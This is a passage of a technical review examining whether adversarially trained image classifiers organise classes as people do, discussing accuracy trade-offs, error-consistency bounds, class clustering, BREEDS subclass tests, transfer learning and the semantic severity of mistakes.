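The theorem applies only when classes overlap, as in the artificial task, where an unaltered example of one class can look exactly like an example of the other. To check whether real datasets overlap this way, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest l-infinity distance between any two training images with different labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. After they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, it was 0.180 on Restricted ImageNet, where the usual budget is 0.005.

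If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfect. An attack smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

This refutes the idea that the 2018 theorem must apply to photographs, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about what networks can do. The construction requires knowing the distance to every image a class could contain, which nobody knows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances only for the images in the datasets.

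They blamed training methods for the loss instead. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93.5% and 43.5%. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise traced the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stressed the amount of training data.

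Later results mostly support this diagnosis. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 has a clean accuracy of 87.1% and a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best single network without add-ons now has a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%, close to the 94.8% clean accuracy of the leaderboard's standard network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained it with 300 million generated images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. Both accuracies have risen, so the early networks were evidently far from any theoretical limit.

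Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The most robust CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 51.1% clean and 20.0% robust accuracy for a WideResNet trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. On the full ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four networks chosen for their high robustness. Their clean accuracy ranges from 71.0% to 79.7%, and their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%.

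To isolate the cost of robustness, one has to compare networks of the same architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026) did so for the leaderboard networks and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, list accuracies for ImageNet networks that include these pairs (with the more robust version where they list two):

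| Architecture | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Difference in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 52.9% | 16.8 | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 64.0% | 12.1 | 35.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.5% | 68.8% | 9.7 | 40.6% |
| Swin-B | 83.6% | 76.2% | 7.4 | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 78.0% | 6.4 | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 78.8% | 73.4% | 5.4 | 48.9% |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy most in small architectures, which early work on human likeness used most often. The standard and adversarially trained models in a pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so the accuracy gap between them is only a rough measure of the loss caused by adversarial training.

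### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far robust accuracy can rise. They used hundreds of training runs to fit formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

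To see whether the remaining 10% was a fault in the formulas, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images their best network had misclassified. An image counted as valid if at least one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if two of the four raters gave it at all. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Assuming people would get all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

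The 90% figure is rough because the sample of people was tiny and consisted of the researchers themselves. It is harder to dispute that some attacks at the most common CIFAR-10 budget change what people see, and this complicates the argument from human perception. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, and the perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues also assigns that label, so a network scores as robust on those images by disagreeing with people. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training create such images too. If so, adversarial training teaches some labels that people would reject.

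### Category information in the discarded features

In the artificial task, the robust classifier ignores 10,000 features that together predict the label better than the single feature it uses. Something similar seems to happen with photographs, since the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on non-robust features alone still classified ordinary images far better than chance. Because these features carry so much information about classes, they may also carry information about how the classes are related.

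Whether losing them makes a network look more or less semantic depends on which classes they separate. Suppose a standard network's hidden layer has two directions. One separates animals from vehicles by 4 units, and the other separates cat from dog, and truck from ship, by 3:

| Class | Animal–vehicle direction | Fine direction |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1.5 |
| dog | 2 | −1.5 |
| truck | −2 | 1.5 |
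| ship | −2 | −1.5 |

In a hypothetical network, cat is 3 units from dog and 4 from truck. If the direction separating cat from dog rests mostly on non-robust features and adversarial training shrinks it to a third, cat is then 1 unit from dog and still 4 from truck. The distances now follow the label hierarchy much more closely, even though the network has learned nothing new about animals and has become worse at telling cats from dogs.

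This network counts as better organised under the definition of semantic organisation. But blurring the training photographs might have the same effect, so the result would be poor evidence that robustness leads a network to human categories. The opposite could also happen. If fine textures such as fur and painted metal help separate animals from vehicles, discarding them would bring cat closer to truck. Clean accuracy on fine labels falls in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell them apart.

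### How an accuracy gap limits error consistency

Unequal accuracy also distorts comparisons with people. The most common behavioural score, error consistency, is meant to be independent of accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed it for comparing networks with people, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

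Here p_i and p_j are the accuracies of the two observers, c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated.

Subtracting the expected agreement makes unrelated errors score zero at any accuracy, but it does not equalise the highest possible score. If the accuracies differ by d, then on at least a share d of the images one observer is right and the other wrong, so c_obs cannot exceed 1 − d. For a given d, the expected agreement is lowest when the two accuracies average 50%, where it equals (1 − d²)/2. Putting both values into the formula gives the upper bound that Qian and colleagues derive:

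$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

A difference of 10 points limits kappa to 0.80, and one of 30 points to 0.45. For accurate observers the true limit is much lower, because the bound is exact only when the accuracies average 50%. One can compute it for any two accuracies by setting c_obs to 1 − d and using the actual c_exp:

| Person's accuracy | Network's accuracy | d | General bound | Highest possible kappa |
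|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The third and fourth rows can represent a standard and a robust network. Even if both networks fail on every image that the person gets wrong, the standard one scores 0.64 and the robust one 0.35. The robust network scores lower because of its additional mistakes, whatever their kind.

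These limits are low enough to matter in practice. *LAION-C* (2025) found scores between people and networks of 0.15 to 0.45, in line with earlier work. Qian and colleagues reanalysed older data in which people and networks classified images reduced to their edges. People were far more accurate than the networks, and kappa fell strongly as the difference in accuracy grew. They concluded that the low human–network scores there were at least partly due to accuracy.

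*More Accurate, Less Human* defends kappa by arguing that a model's accuracy and which images it gets wrong can vary independently. Kappa's expected value for unrelated errors does not depend on accuracy, but its maximum possible value does.

A second limitation of kappa is that it records only whether an answer was correct, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes. Calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck, so a network whose mistakes followed the label hierarchy perfectly would not get a higher kappa for it.

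### Designs that control for accuracy

The simplest correction is to divide each score by the highest value its accuracies allow. If the standard network in the table scored 0.30 and the robust one 0.20, the standard network would seem closer to people. After the division, the scores would be 0.47 and 0.57, and the robust network would seem closer. Neither order is clearly right. When a person errs on only 5% of images, a set of 1,000 contains about 50 human errors, so the result depends heavily on chance. Images that people find harder would give a steadier estimate.

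Another approach scores networks without a correct answer. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which two robust networks disagreed and asked people to choose between the two networks' classes. They scored networks by agreement with the person's choice, so mistakes on ordinary photographs did not directly lower the score. Among 17 other robust networks, neither clean nor robust accuracy correlated significantly with agreement, but a moderate correlation could go undetected in a sample that small. The study included no standard networks, so it cannot show what adversarial training changed. Qian and colleagues instead correlate the strength of evidence for each class inside two networks or brains, without using their final answers.

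Robust and standard networks that happen to have equal accuracy usually differ in some other way that can distort the comparison. In the list from Qian and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 and a robust Swin-B both have a clean accuracy of about 76%, but their architectures have little in common. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is within about a point of the leaderboard's standard network, but it learned from 300 million additional images. Some ensembles on RobustBench reach 95% clean accuracy and nearly 70% robust accuracy, but they combine a robust network with a standard one, so any human-like grouping could come from either.

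A convincing accuracy-matched comparison would start with one architecture and one set of training images, including any generated ones. Researchers would train robust networks at several budgets, since Srinivas and colleagues found that too much robust training reduces both accuracy and the recognisability of gradients. They would then weaken standard networks to the same clean accuracy in more than one way, such as using fewer training images, stopping training early or blurring the photographs. Each method removes different information, so an advantage over networks weakened in only one way would mean little.

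The networks being compared should also have matching accuracy on coarse labels. Two networks that each classify 80% of images correctly can differ greatly in how often they confuse an animal with a vehicle. Reporting both fine and coarse accuracy would show whether adversarial training had preserved the coarse distinction or only weakened the fine ones.

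## Class clustering and recognition of unseen subclasses in CIFAR and ImageNet subsets

Gradients and reconstructed images show what a network responds to, but not whether it places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks. The most direct evidence on that comes from Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), who compared robust and standard networks on small datasets whose classes fall into a few superclasses in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. The robust networks clearly grouped classes by superclass, while the standard ones did so very little. They concluded that adversarial training leads a network to extract more semantic features.

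### One weight vector per class

A deep network alternates linear steps, which only multiply and add, with nonlinear ones, such as the ReLU units that turn negative values into zero. Because of the nonlinear steps, a pixel's effect on the "cat" score depends on the rest of the image, so no single list of weights describes "cat" for the whole network. Bai and colleagues obtained such a list by stripping out the nonlinear parts:

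1. Take a trained network and delete its ReLU layers and its batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Replace max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, with average pooling.
2. Feed any image through the stripped network and backpropagate each class score to the pixels. What remains is linear, so the gradient is the same for every image. It gives one weight vector per class, with 3,072 entries for CIFAR-10.
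3. Compute the cosine of the angle between every pair of class vectors:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{W_i^{\top} W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert_2\,\lVert W_j\rVert_2}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the class vectors are (2, 1) for cat, (1, 2) for dog and (−2, −1) for truck. Each vector has length √5, so every cosine is the dot product divided by 5. For cat and dog this is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8, for cat and truck (−4 − 1)/5 = −1, and for dog and truck (−2 − 2)/5 = −0.8:

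| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| truck | −1 | −0.8 | 1 |

A change to the image that raises the cat score tends to raise the dog score too and lower the truck score. With more classes, a network that groups them by superclass produces square blocks of high values.

Bai and colleagues found such blocks in a VGG-16 network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The cosines were close to +1 among the six animals and among the four vehicles, and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. They found similar blocks in robust ResNet-18 networks, trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, on three other datasets. STL-10 has ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-20 has 20 classes from four CIFAR-100 superclasses (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people), and ImageNet-10 has ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, divided into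 animals and non-animals. The blocks were weak in the standard networks. The evidence is a set of coloured matrices that readers have to compare by eye, as they did with the early gradient pictures.

### A single axis from animals to vehicles

The weak blocks in standard networks are surprising because other methods find the hierarchy there. The confusions of standard ImageNet classifiers follow WordNet, and *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) derived trees from two CIFAR-10 classifiers that largely matched WordNet's. Standard networks may contain the grouping but lose it when their nonlinear parts are removed. Adversarial training makes a network's scores change more smoothly with the image, so a robust network may lose less in this removal. Bai and colleagues offer only an intuition that the class directions remain afterward.

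They also tested a small network with no nonlinear steps, which needs no stripping. With standard training on CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 39.5% and a robust accuracy of 4.4% against PGD. With adversarial training, the figures were 29.2% and 20.8%, and the blocks appeared, so the effect isn't just a by-product of the stripping.

This control also weakens the semantic interpretation, because the blocks appear even in a linear model that misclassifies seven images in ten. In a linear model, the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of pixel values at fixed positions. The score can depend on whether an image is blue at the top or brown in the middle, but the model cannot detect whiskers regardless of where they appear. The blocks can therefore arise without any features like whiskers or wheels.

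Cosines near +1 and −1 also mean that all ten vectors lie almost along one line, with animals pointing one way and vehicles the other. The matrix therefore records a single contrast and cannot show whether cats are closer to dogs than to frogs. The contrast might be between living things and machines, but it might also be between backgrounds of grass or earth and backgrounds of sky, sea or road.

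Adversarial training could produce such an axis just by weakening everything else, as it did in the linear classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues. In the earlier hypothetical network, the class vectors would be cat at (2, 1.5), dog at (2, −1.5), truck at (−2, 1.5) and ship at (−2, −1.5). The cosine is 0.28 for cat and dog and −0.28 for cat and truck. If adversarial training shrinks the second coordinate to a third of its size, the cosines become 0.88 and −0.88, which would look like strong blocks.

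The contrast between animals and man-made objects may come from the images themselves. According to *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* (2022), a network trained on CIFAR-100 without labels or adversarial attacks put most animals on one side of a map and man-made objects on the other, and separated the superclasses well. It also put flatfish among the people, because the photographs often show fishermen holding their catch. Clusters can evidently reflect photographers' habits as well as human categories.

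With more than two superclasses, the cosines cannot all be +1 within groups and −1 between them. If the fish and people vectors both point in the opposite direction from the flower vectors, then they point in the same direction as each other. Four evenly spread groups have cosines of −1/3 between them. Of the four datasets, only CIFAR-20 could therefore show more than one axis, and its hierarchy has only one level above the classes.

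### Distances between class centres

Bai and colleagues also measured the intact networks. They averaged the features of each class to obtain a centre Z, and divided the distance between two centres by the largest distance from the first one to any class:

$$F(a,b) = \frac{\lVert Z_a - Z_b\rVert_2}{\max_{c\neq a}\lVert Z_a - Z_c\rVert_2}$$

In the hypothetical network, the centre for cat is 3 units from dog, 4 from truck and 5 from ship, so F is 0.6 for dog, 0.8 for truck and 1 for ship. After the shrinking, these values are 0.24, 0.97 and 1. Real robust networks showed the same kind of grouping more clearly than standard ones. This comparison of real networks is better evidence than the cosines because nobody has altered the networks and it measures semantic organisation directly.

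But classification errors can also make similar classes cluster. A network could place every image at one of three points, each one unit from the others, according to the class it predicts. If it makes no errors, the centres for cat, dog and truck are all one unit apart. If it mistakes 30% of cats for dogs and 30% of dogs for cats, those two centres are only 0.4 apart, while each is still 0.89 from truck. If both error rates are 5%, the distances are 0.9 and 0.98. A robust network's additional mistakes on test images would therefore pull similar classes together even if it had no other grouping. The right comparison would be a standard network weakened to the same accuracy.

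Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found adversarially trained networks in which the grouping vanishes. They studied neural collapse, which often occurs when training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly. The images of each class bunch up around their centre, and the centres spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Measured from their common mean, the centres of C classes then have cosines of

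$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which is −1/9 for CIFAR-10. In such a network cat is exactly as far from dog as from truck.

After 400 epochs (passes through the training data), the ResNet-18 and VGG networks classified all the training images correctly, both with and without an attack. The centres approached the equidistant arrangement under both standard and adversarial training. With adversarial training, the attacked images formed the same arrangement as the unaltered ones but were more spread out around the centres.

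This conflicts with the idea that adversarial training inherently arranges classes hierarchically, but it does not contradict the matrices of Bai and colleagues, who trained for 200 epochs. Su and colleagues saw no collapse with TRADES, the variant that balances clean and robust accuracy. They also saw none on test images, where robust networks were even further from collapse than standard ones. Whether a robust network groups its classes can therefore depend on the loss, the length of training and the images used to measure the grouping. The classes are not equally spaced on test images, where the networks make mistakes, which also fits the suspicion that errors account for part of the grouping.

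### Attacks between classes and a penalty that enforces the grouping

Bai and colleagues built another matrix by attacking CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 and recording how often images of each class were classified as each of the others. Attacks on the robust network often changed the prediction from one animal to another but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. The standard network's matrix had less of this structure, but the attack may have been too strong to reveal any. Su and colleagues found that, at the same budget, attacks aimed at a chosen class always succeeded on standard networks. If every attack succeeds, the success rates cannot show which classes are close. A smaller budget for the standard network would make the comparison fairer.

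If the grouping helps a network resist attacks, strengthening it should help more. Bai and colleagues took the groups from a robust network's cosine matrix, rounding every entry to +1 or −1. They then retrained from scratch with a penalty that pulls the scores of the vehicle classes towards one average and those of the animal classes towards another. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the checkpoint with the best results and at the end of training:

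| Checkpoint | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | adversarial | 84.20% | 50.12% | 46.58% |
| best | adversarial with penalty | 85.43% | 52.54% | 47.21% |
| last | adversarial | 84.27% | 46.50% | 41.90% |
| last | adversarial with penalty | 85.53% | 47.78% | 43.21% |

At the best checkpoint, the penalty adds 2.42 points against PGD but only 0.63 against AutoAttack, which is the more reliable test. Bai and colleagues emphasise a gain of 1.31 points, but this is for the last checkpoint, after robustness had declined. The penalty also raised the clean accuracy of standard training from 92.75% to 93.54%.

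These gains are modest, and their cause is uncertain. Keeping class scores close together within a group might help no matter how the classes are grouped. Bai and colleagues only compared training with the penalty to training without it. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen groups of four and six classes would show whether the division into animals and vehicles matters.

Researchers continue to build label hierarchies into robust training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using images and labels at several levels of abstraction. With five label trees, its method beats a recent rival by 1% in clean accuracy and 1.5% in robust accuracy. This supports using label hierarchies to improve robustness, but it isn't evidence about whether robust training produces such hierarchies, since the researchers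 supply the trees.

### Recognising subclasses missing from training

If a network has learned what fish have in common, it should recognise a kind of fish it was not trained on. Bai and colleagues trained networks on four of the five subclasses in each CIFAR-20 superclass and tested them on the fifth. The networks were trained on fine labels, but an answer counted as correct if it belonged to the right superclass. If sharks were missing from training, calling a shark a trout would be right and calling it a tulip would be wrong. This is a fairly direct test of semantic organisation, because ordinary training never labels trout and rays as related.

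The robust networks here had a budget of only 2/255. The last column gives the accuracy after 20 more epochs of training on the new subclasses:

| Architecture | Training | Known subclasses | New subclasses | Drop in points | New, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 90.93% | 80.75% | 10.18 | 94.25% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 87.94% | 82.50% | 5.44 | 94.40% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial with penalty | 88.25% | 84.75% | 3.50 | 94.75% |
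| DenseNet-121 | standard | 92.31% | 77.25% | 15.06 | 95.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | adversarial | 90.18% | 81.00% | 9.18 | 95.75% |
| DenseNet-121 | adversarial with penalty | 91.37% | 85.25% | 6.12 | 96.50% |
| AlexNet | standard | 85.50% | 71.75% | 13.75 | 86.70% |
| AlexNet | adversarial | 84.75% | 72.75% | 12.00 | 87.50% |
| AlexNet | adversarial with penalty | 90.68% | 75.25% | 15.43 | 89.25% |

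In all three architectures, the robust network recognises the new subclasses better than the standard one, despite its lower accuracy on the known ones. This is the best support so far for the claim that adversarially trained classifiers learn human semantic categories, because lower accuracy alone should have made the robust networks worse at recognising new subclasses.

Comparing the drops in accuracy, however, overstates the robust networks' advantage on new subclasses. For ResNet-18, the robust network's drop is 4.74 points smaller, but 2.99 of those points come from its lower accuracy on known subclasses and only 1.75 from better recognition of new ones. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so four new subclasses provide 400 images, and 1.75 points is seven images. The advantage is 15 images for DenseNet-121 and four for AlexNet. After fine-tuning, the two ResNet-18 networks differ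 by 0.15 points, less than one image in 400.

Bai and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 test with other superclasses:

| Superclasses | New subclasses, standard | New subclasses, robust |
|---|---|---|
| four chosen to be very different (CIFAR-20) | 80.75% | 82.50% |
| four chosen at random | 61.75% | 63.00% |
| five, three subclasses each in training | 59.40% | 59.60% |
| five, four subclasses each in training | 63.00% | 68.40% |
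| six | 56.50% | 56.83% |
| four from Tiny-ImageNet | 73.61% | 75.11% |
| four groups of mammals | 30.25% | 28.00% |

The robust network leads in six of the seven rows, but the lead is only two images in two of those rows. It is large in one row, at 5.4 points.

The exception is the all-mammal row. Its groups are large carnivores, large omnivores and herbivores, medium-sized mammals and small mammals, and guessing would give 25%. Both networks fail almost completely. This is understandable, since the groups depend on size and diet, and CIFAR-100 puts wolves and foxes in different ones. But this is also the only row whose superclasses all belong to one broader category, and the robust network's advantage disappears there.

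Recognition of new subclasses also depends on the perturbation budget. On the four random superclasses, Bai and colleagues tried budgets from 0.5/255 to 3/255. Up to 2/255, the robust networks scored between 62.50% and 64.00% on new subclasses, compared with 61.75% for the standard network. At 3/255 the score fell to 60.25%. The networks with the clearest blocks in their matrices were trained at 8/255, so they are not the networks that recognized new subclasses better. If the blocks measured the kind of grouping that helps with new subclasses, one would expect more robustness to help, at least up to 8/255.

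### BREEDS

Bai and colleagues took the idea of testing on new subclasses from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of larger and more carefully built tests based on ImageNet. ImageNet takes its hierarchy from WordNet, which puts "umbrella" and "roof" under "covering", although they look nothing alike. WordNet's "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch, and some of its entries have several parents. Before building the tests, Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by removing groups that carry no visual information, moving categories of similar specificity to the same level and giving each category a single parent.

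They then chose superclasses at a given depth and randomly split the subclasses of each between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and have to recognise a papillon. There are four tasks:

- Entity-13 has broad superclasses such as "mammal" and "appliance", with 20 subclasses each.
- Entity-30 is one level deeper, with superclasses such as "carnivore" and "fruit" and eight subclasses each.
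- Living-17 is another level down and includes "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "bear", with four subclasses each.
- Non-living-26 is at the same depth as Living-17, with superclasses such as "fence" and "ball" and again four subclasses each.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested human annotators, who saw 20 example pictures from each of two unnamed groups and then sorted 12 new ones. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new pictures showed subclasses missing from the examples. Standard networks lost more than 30 percentage points on most of the full tasks. On the two-group version, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

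The robust networks in BREEDS had an l2 budget of 0.5 or 1. These are the accuracies on new subclasses for a budget of 0.5, with the standard network first in each pair. In the last two columns, Santurkar and colleagues had retrained the final layer on the new subclasses and left the rest of the network unchanged:

| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, final layer retrained | ResNet-50, final layer retrained |
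|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 61.5 / 61.1 | 62.5 / 63.0 | 76.7 / 74.9 | 79.3 / 80.1 |
| Entity-30 | 50.0 / 48.9 | 51.2 / 50.7 | 73.1 / 71.3 | 77.6 / 78.9 |
| Living-17 | 58.2 / 55.8 | 58.2 / 56.0 | 83.4 / 83.0 | 86.0 / 87.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 41.9 / 41.0 | 41.8 / 42.6 | 73.5 / 72.4 | 76.6 / 78.8 |

Without retraining, the robust ResNet-18 does worse than the standard one in every task, while the robust ResNet-50 does better in two and worse in two. Most of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which range from about 1.2 points for the Entity tasks to 2.4 for Living-17. At a budget of 1, the robust network does worse in all eight comparisons. Retraining the final layer gives the robust ResNet-50 a consistent lead of 0.8 to 2.3 points at the smaller budget.

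Santurkar and colleagues preferred to compare relative accuracy, the accuracy on new subclasses divided by that on known ones, to account for the robust networks' lower accuracy on known subclasses. By this measure, adversarial training raises ResNet-50's score from 68.3% to 70.1% on Entity-13 but lowers it from 63.0% to 61.6% on Living-17. They concluded that neither adversarial training nor the other methods they tried improved relative accuracy by more than a few points. One of those methods, blanking out a random block of each training image, matched or slightly beat standard training on new subclasses in all four tasks with ResNet-18, so it did better than adversarial training without using attacks.

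The results of Bai and colleagues are more favourable to robust networks, which may be partly because the training labels differ. In BREEDS the network is trained on the coarse labels, so even the standard network learns to group bloodhounds with Pekinese. In the 2021 test the network has to form the groups without those labels, which leaves more room for adversarial training to help. The tasks also sit at different levels of the label hierarchy. Living-17 requires separating dogs from wolves and foxes, and there both robust architectures trail the standard ones by more than two points. Together with the failure on the four groups of mammals, this suggests that any benefit is confined to broad categories.

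Other methods have since done better on these tasks. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) built the label hierarchy into the network and raised accuracy on new Living-17 subclasses by about 1.7 to 3.5%. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers based on diffusion models, which learn to generate images of each class. At equal accuracy on known subclasses, these classifiers recognised new subclasses in Living-17 and Entity-30 better than the networks in the original BREEDS study, including the adversarially trained ones. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

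### Transfer to other datasets

Retraining the final layer is a simple form of transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset provides features for another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and standard ImageNet networks on 12 other datasets. They first kept the features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, choosing the best architecture and budget for each dataset. The robust networks had the higher average on all 12:

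| Dataset | Standard features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 91.92% | 92.08% |

When they then fine-tuned the whole network, the advantage shrank to about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1 point on CIFAR-10, and disappeared on Pets.

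The robust networks made these gains despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues proposed that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. In support, they found that across six architectures trained with the same l2 budget of 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy almost perfectly (R² = 0.97). So the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training can hide some of the benefit to a network's features.

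But a network can transfer well without learning human categories. The new classifier receives labels for the new classes and can use any information in the features, even if they place cats next to trucks. Blur can also explain the large gains on CIFAR. Salman and colleagues had to enlarge the 32 × 32 CIFAR images to ImageNet size, which makes them blurry. A robust network relies less on fine detail, so the blur affects it less.

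Their own control experiment supports this. The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. They then repeated the comparison after shrinking the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again, which lowered the resolution but left the categories unchanged. The relation between budget and accuracy now looked almost the same on every dataset as it had on CIFAR.

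Salman and colleagues suggest that this depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are. If a single pixel decides the class and its value differs by δ between two classes, a network trained to ignore changes larger than δ cannot tell them apart. Tasks that depend on small visual differences therefore need a small budget. They consider their evidence only suggestive, but it fits the decline at 3/255 in Bai and colleagues' tests and the weak results for robust networks on Living-17.

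### Testing more than one level

BREEDS varies the depth of its categories, but it measures accuracy, not distances between classes. No one appears to have repeated the matrices of Bai and colleagues on a tree with several levels, where pictures of matrices would be hard to read anyway. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) shows how to measure clustering with numbers instead. It trains networks on BREEDS superclasses, uses an algorithm to group the hidden-layer features into clusters, and checks how well the clusters match the subclasses. One of its scores, purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. A cluster of eight terriers and two poodles has a purity of 80%.

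A tree with several levels also needs a separate measurement at each level. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) does this for networks adjusted in the study to match human similarity judgements. It compares pairs of images from the same narrow category (such as terriers), the same everyday category (dogs), the same broad category (animals) and different broad categories. After the adjustment, images sharing a category at any of these levels tended to move closer together, while images from different broad categories moved apart. Adversarial training might change only the distance between animals and vehicles, or it might also bring dogs closer to cats than to frogs. Measuring a robust network and an accuracy-matched standard one in this way would show which of these happens.

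## How semantically close the mistakes of robust networks are

A network that places cats near dogs should usually output "dog" or another animal when it misclassifies a cat. If adversarial training teaches networks to organise classes as people do, robust networks' mistakes should be closer in meaning to the correct label than those of standard networks. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on whether the test images are unaltered, corrupted by ordinary defects such as blur, or attacked.

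### The contrary result on CIFAR-100

In 2022 Abreu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, once with standard training and once with adversarial training at an l2 budget of 1. They scored the wrong answers by average WordNet path similarity and by the share that fell inside the correct superclass. The two measures showed almost the same trends.

On unaltered images, the standard network made the mildest mistakes of the six networks in the study. The robust network's mistakes were considerably more severe. This was still true under l2 attacks with budgets between 1.5 and 2.0.

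The robust network was only a baseline, since the aim of the study was to make mistakes milder. For an image x with label y, their own method takes the five classes closest to y in WordNet, picks one of them at random as a target t, and perturbs the image towards it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t)$$

For example, an attack might perturb an image of a maple towards "oak", and the network then trains on that image, still labelled "maple". With a budget of 1 these attacks often failed early in training, so Abreu and colleagues also tried 2.5. Neither budget led to milder mistakes than the standard network made. That isn't very surprising, because keeping the label "maple" teaches the network not to confuse maples with oaks, which is the kind of mild mistake they wanted it to make.

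They then labelled each perturbed image half "maple" and half "oak", which helped slightly. Finally, they followed 200 epochs of this training with 100 epochs of standard training. The resulting network recovered some of the performance lost on unaltered images and made the mildest mistakes of all the networks under strong attack.

They also tested the standard, robust and staged networks on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows on how many kinds each network had the largest share of mistakes inside the right superclass:

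| Corruption level | Standard | Robust | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 (most severe) | 4 | 6 | 9 |

At level 5, the staged network beat the standard one on 15 of the 19 kinds of corruption, and the robust network beat the standard one on at least 6 of those 15, possibly all. So the contrary result does not extend to badly corrupted images, possibly because severe blur or noise destroys the fine detail that standard networks rely on.

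### Two hypotheses about non-robust features

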